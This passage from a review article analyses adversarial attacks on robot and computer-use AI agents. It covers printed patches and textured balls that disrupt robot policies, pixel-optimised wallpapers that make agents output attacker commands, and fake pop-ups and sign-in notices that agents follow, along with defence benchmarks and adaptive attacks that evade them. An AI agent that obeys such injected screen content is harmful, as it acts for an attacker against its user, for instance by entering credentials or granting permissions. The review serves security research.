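Random noise had almost no effect on the retrained policy, which also resisted the optimised patches better than before and performed nearly as well as it had under normal conditions. It still failed most tasks under attack, including 91% of those in Long with the patch used in its training. Xu and colleagues do not make clear whether they computed new patches against the new encoder, which matters because it took new attacks to expose the weaknesses of retrained Go programs.

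The defence was tested only on noise-like patches, and it may not extend to natural-looking ones. An encoder can safely learn to ignore squares of noise because they never matter to the task, but if it ignored everything that looks like a cup, the robot couldn't pick one up when it needed to. Xu and colleagues raise a related problem. A training patch may cover an important object, in which case the encoder learns to represent something that isn't visible in the image.

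### Trials on real robots

Only two of these studies give success rates for real hardware. Wang and colleagues printed an 18 cm square and mounted it facing the camera above a robot arm. Yang and colleagues 3D-printed their textured ball for a real two-armed robot.

| Added to the scene | Policy | Task | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | OpenVLA | Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
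| Printed patch | OpenVLA | Move a tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |
| Textured ball | RDT | Average of five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Textured ball | Pi0 | Average of five tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% |

Wang and colleagues ran 50 trials per condition. The 95% confidence intervals for the drop in success are about 45 to 75 percentage points for the bottle and 34 to 66 for the tiger, so chance cannot explain either result. They did not test a printed square without an adversarial pattern. In simulation, control patches lowered OpenVLA's success by 16 points in one study and 21 in another. A control square would have to lower this robot's success by 30 points for the bottle and 25 for the tiger to account for half of the drop. The adversarial pattern therefore probably caused most of the drop, but only a trial with a control square could confirm this.

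Wang and colleagues designed the patch on the assumption that the attacker could watch only the beginning of the robot's task. This is more realistic than assuming the attacker can see the whole task in advance, but the attacker also needs information from inside the model. In the simulated tests, computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, so a robot doing a short task might nearly finish before the patch was ready. The attack is more practical against a robot that repeats the same job.

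The ball lowered success by 25.6 percentage points for RDT and 31.8 for Pi0. The 81.4% and 82.2% that Yang and colleagues report as drops in success rate are the shares of the simulated drop that remained on the real robot. As in simulation, they did not test a plain ball for comparison.

Han and colleagues tested their natural-looking patch on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stop, because nothing else changed. But they give no success rate and don't describe a trial with an ordinary picture, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the attack is or how much the picture's content matters. Liu and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, but they give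 no numbers in the main paper.

### Images that take over an agent on a computer

A computer-operating agent receives a task from its user, looks at a screenshot, and chooses a mouse click or keystroke. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked such agents by faintly changing the pixels of an image on the screen, either the desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post. The image filled about a seventh of the screenshot. It contained no readable message but was meant to make the agent output an exact sequence of commands chosen by the attacker.

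The attack targeted agents built on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models in a simulated Windows environment. An image optimised for one task and one screen always worked on that combination. It often worked for other tasks on the same screen, but never on a screen with a different layout. Images optimised over 12 tasks and 12 screens succeeded every time on new tasks and screens when the model always chose its most probable output, and 75% to 90% of the time when its outputs were more random.

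One attack image, optimised on three versions of Llama together, worked more than 90% of the time on those versions but failed on a fourth, which differed from one of the three only in lacking the final training to follow instructions. An attacker would therefore need the weights of the exact model in use, which the makers of closed models do not publish. Aichberger and colleagues proposed defences, such as a separate check that compares each action with the user's request without looking at the screen, but they didn't test any of them.

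They argue that even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of systems if agents had hundreds of millions of users. The arithmetic is right, but the one in a million is hypothetical. The actual rate depends on how often an agent meets a malicious image, how often it runs the right model, and whether the image works. The experiments measure only whether the image works. The same is true of the robot tests, where the researchers put the patch or ball in view themselves, so none of these studies measures how common such attacks are.

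### Pop-ups

An attacker can use pop-ups without knowing the model's weights. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to two standard test environments. Agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average, and their success rate at the original tasks fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not help.

Those pop-ups gave direct instructions to click, and many later ones also stated what the attacker wanted. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested attacks closer to everyday browsing. While an agent does a task such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television on a shopping site, a notice asks it to sign in again, prove that it is human, or allow notifications. The wording is ordinary, and only the page's code, which the screenshot doesn't show,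 reveals that the button leads to the attacker.

An attack counted as successful if the agent typed something into a false sign-in page, granted a permission or requested a file. With no defence, attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs against an agent that works only from screenshots, and in 89.3% against one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

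The next table covers the agent that sees only screenshots. The first column comes from a different set of pages that offered an explicit download, so its rates are only roughly comparable with those in the other columns. In the last column, the attacker knew how the defence worked and used a language model to reword the notice and change its background, with up to ten attempts.

| Defence | Explicit pop-up | Ordinary notice | Ordinary notice adapted to the defence |
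|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | – |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 67.3% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Examples of refusing bad requests | 0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B, which classifies the page | 0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which checks the screenshot | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the task | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

WARD-2B blocked every explicit pop-up but almost none of the ordinary notices. SnapGuard appeared to work against both, but nearly all of its alarms came from a test of the page's visual complexity. Plain areas of the image had triggered them, not the deception, so the attacker could evade SnapGuard by changing the page's appearance. The adapted notices succeeded in about 92% of runs for both kinds of agent, averaged over all the defences.

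Notices adapted on Qwen also worked on two other open models without changes. Success rates for the two kinds of agent averaged 84.1% and 92.2% on Gemma-4-12B, and 94.7% and 83.9% on Muse-Glimmer-30B. These averages cover only notices that had already worked on Qwen, but the notices still transferred much better than the optimised images. A notice about an expired session means the same thing to every model that can read, just as a fake ball in Pong meant the same thing to every policy that had learned the game. The study did not include any of the strongest commercial models, so its rates may not apply to them.

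Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The success rate of the ordinary notices fell to zero, but the detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other agent. The zero also applies only to the original notices, so it doesn't show that the retrained detector would stop new ones adapted to it.

### Misreading a screen and obeying it

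An optimised wallpaper and a sign-in notice can both make an agent do what an attacker wants, but they cause different errors. The wallpaper contains no request, so an agent that outputs the attacker's commands has misperceived the image. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes another attack that causes misperception. It adds ordinary-looking icons, which contain no instructions, to a screenshot and counts as a success when the agent clicks outside the correct target. The successful examples include one against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

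An agent that follows an explicit pop-up has read it correctly and obeyed someone other than its user. When Zhang and colleagues measured this separately for the agent that also receives a list of buttons, it tried to follow the explicit instructions in 98.8% of runs but completed the attacker's task in only 35.1%, mostly because the longer tasks were too hard for it. A more capable agent that tried to follow such instructions as often could do more harm.

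The ordinary notices are a third case, because signing in again after a session expires is often the right thing to do and nothing in the screenshot shows that this notice is false. Like the car that is shown a forged empty crossing, the agent needs information from elsewhere, such as the address behind the button, and has to use it well. WARD is designed to take in the page's code as well as the screenshot, but the fixed notices still succeeded in 87% of runs when WARD-2B protected the agent that had the list of buttons.

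The design of the test also affects how much a successful attack is the agent's fault. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each pop-up has a single button. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes pop-ups generated to fit the agent's current task, with one button to accept and another to reject. Either button closes the pop-up, but the attack succeeds only if the agent accepts. This distinguishes an agent that acts on the message from one that is only trying to close the pop-up.

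Few studies test misperception and deception on the same agents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a paper on security for the whole system around an agent, uses both an optimised image and false pop-ups placed in advertising banners. Testing both is useful because a defence may stop one and miss the other. For example, an encoder trained to ignore pixel changes would still encode a false notice accurately, and an agent trained to distrust notices could still click on a decoy icon.
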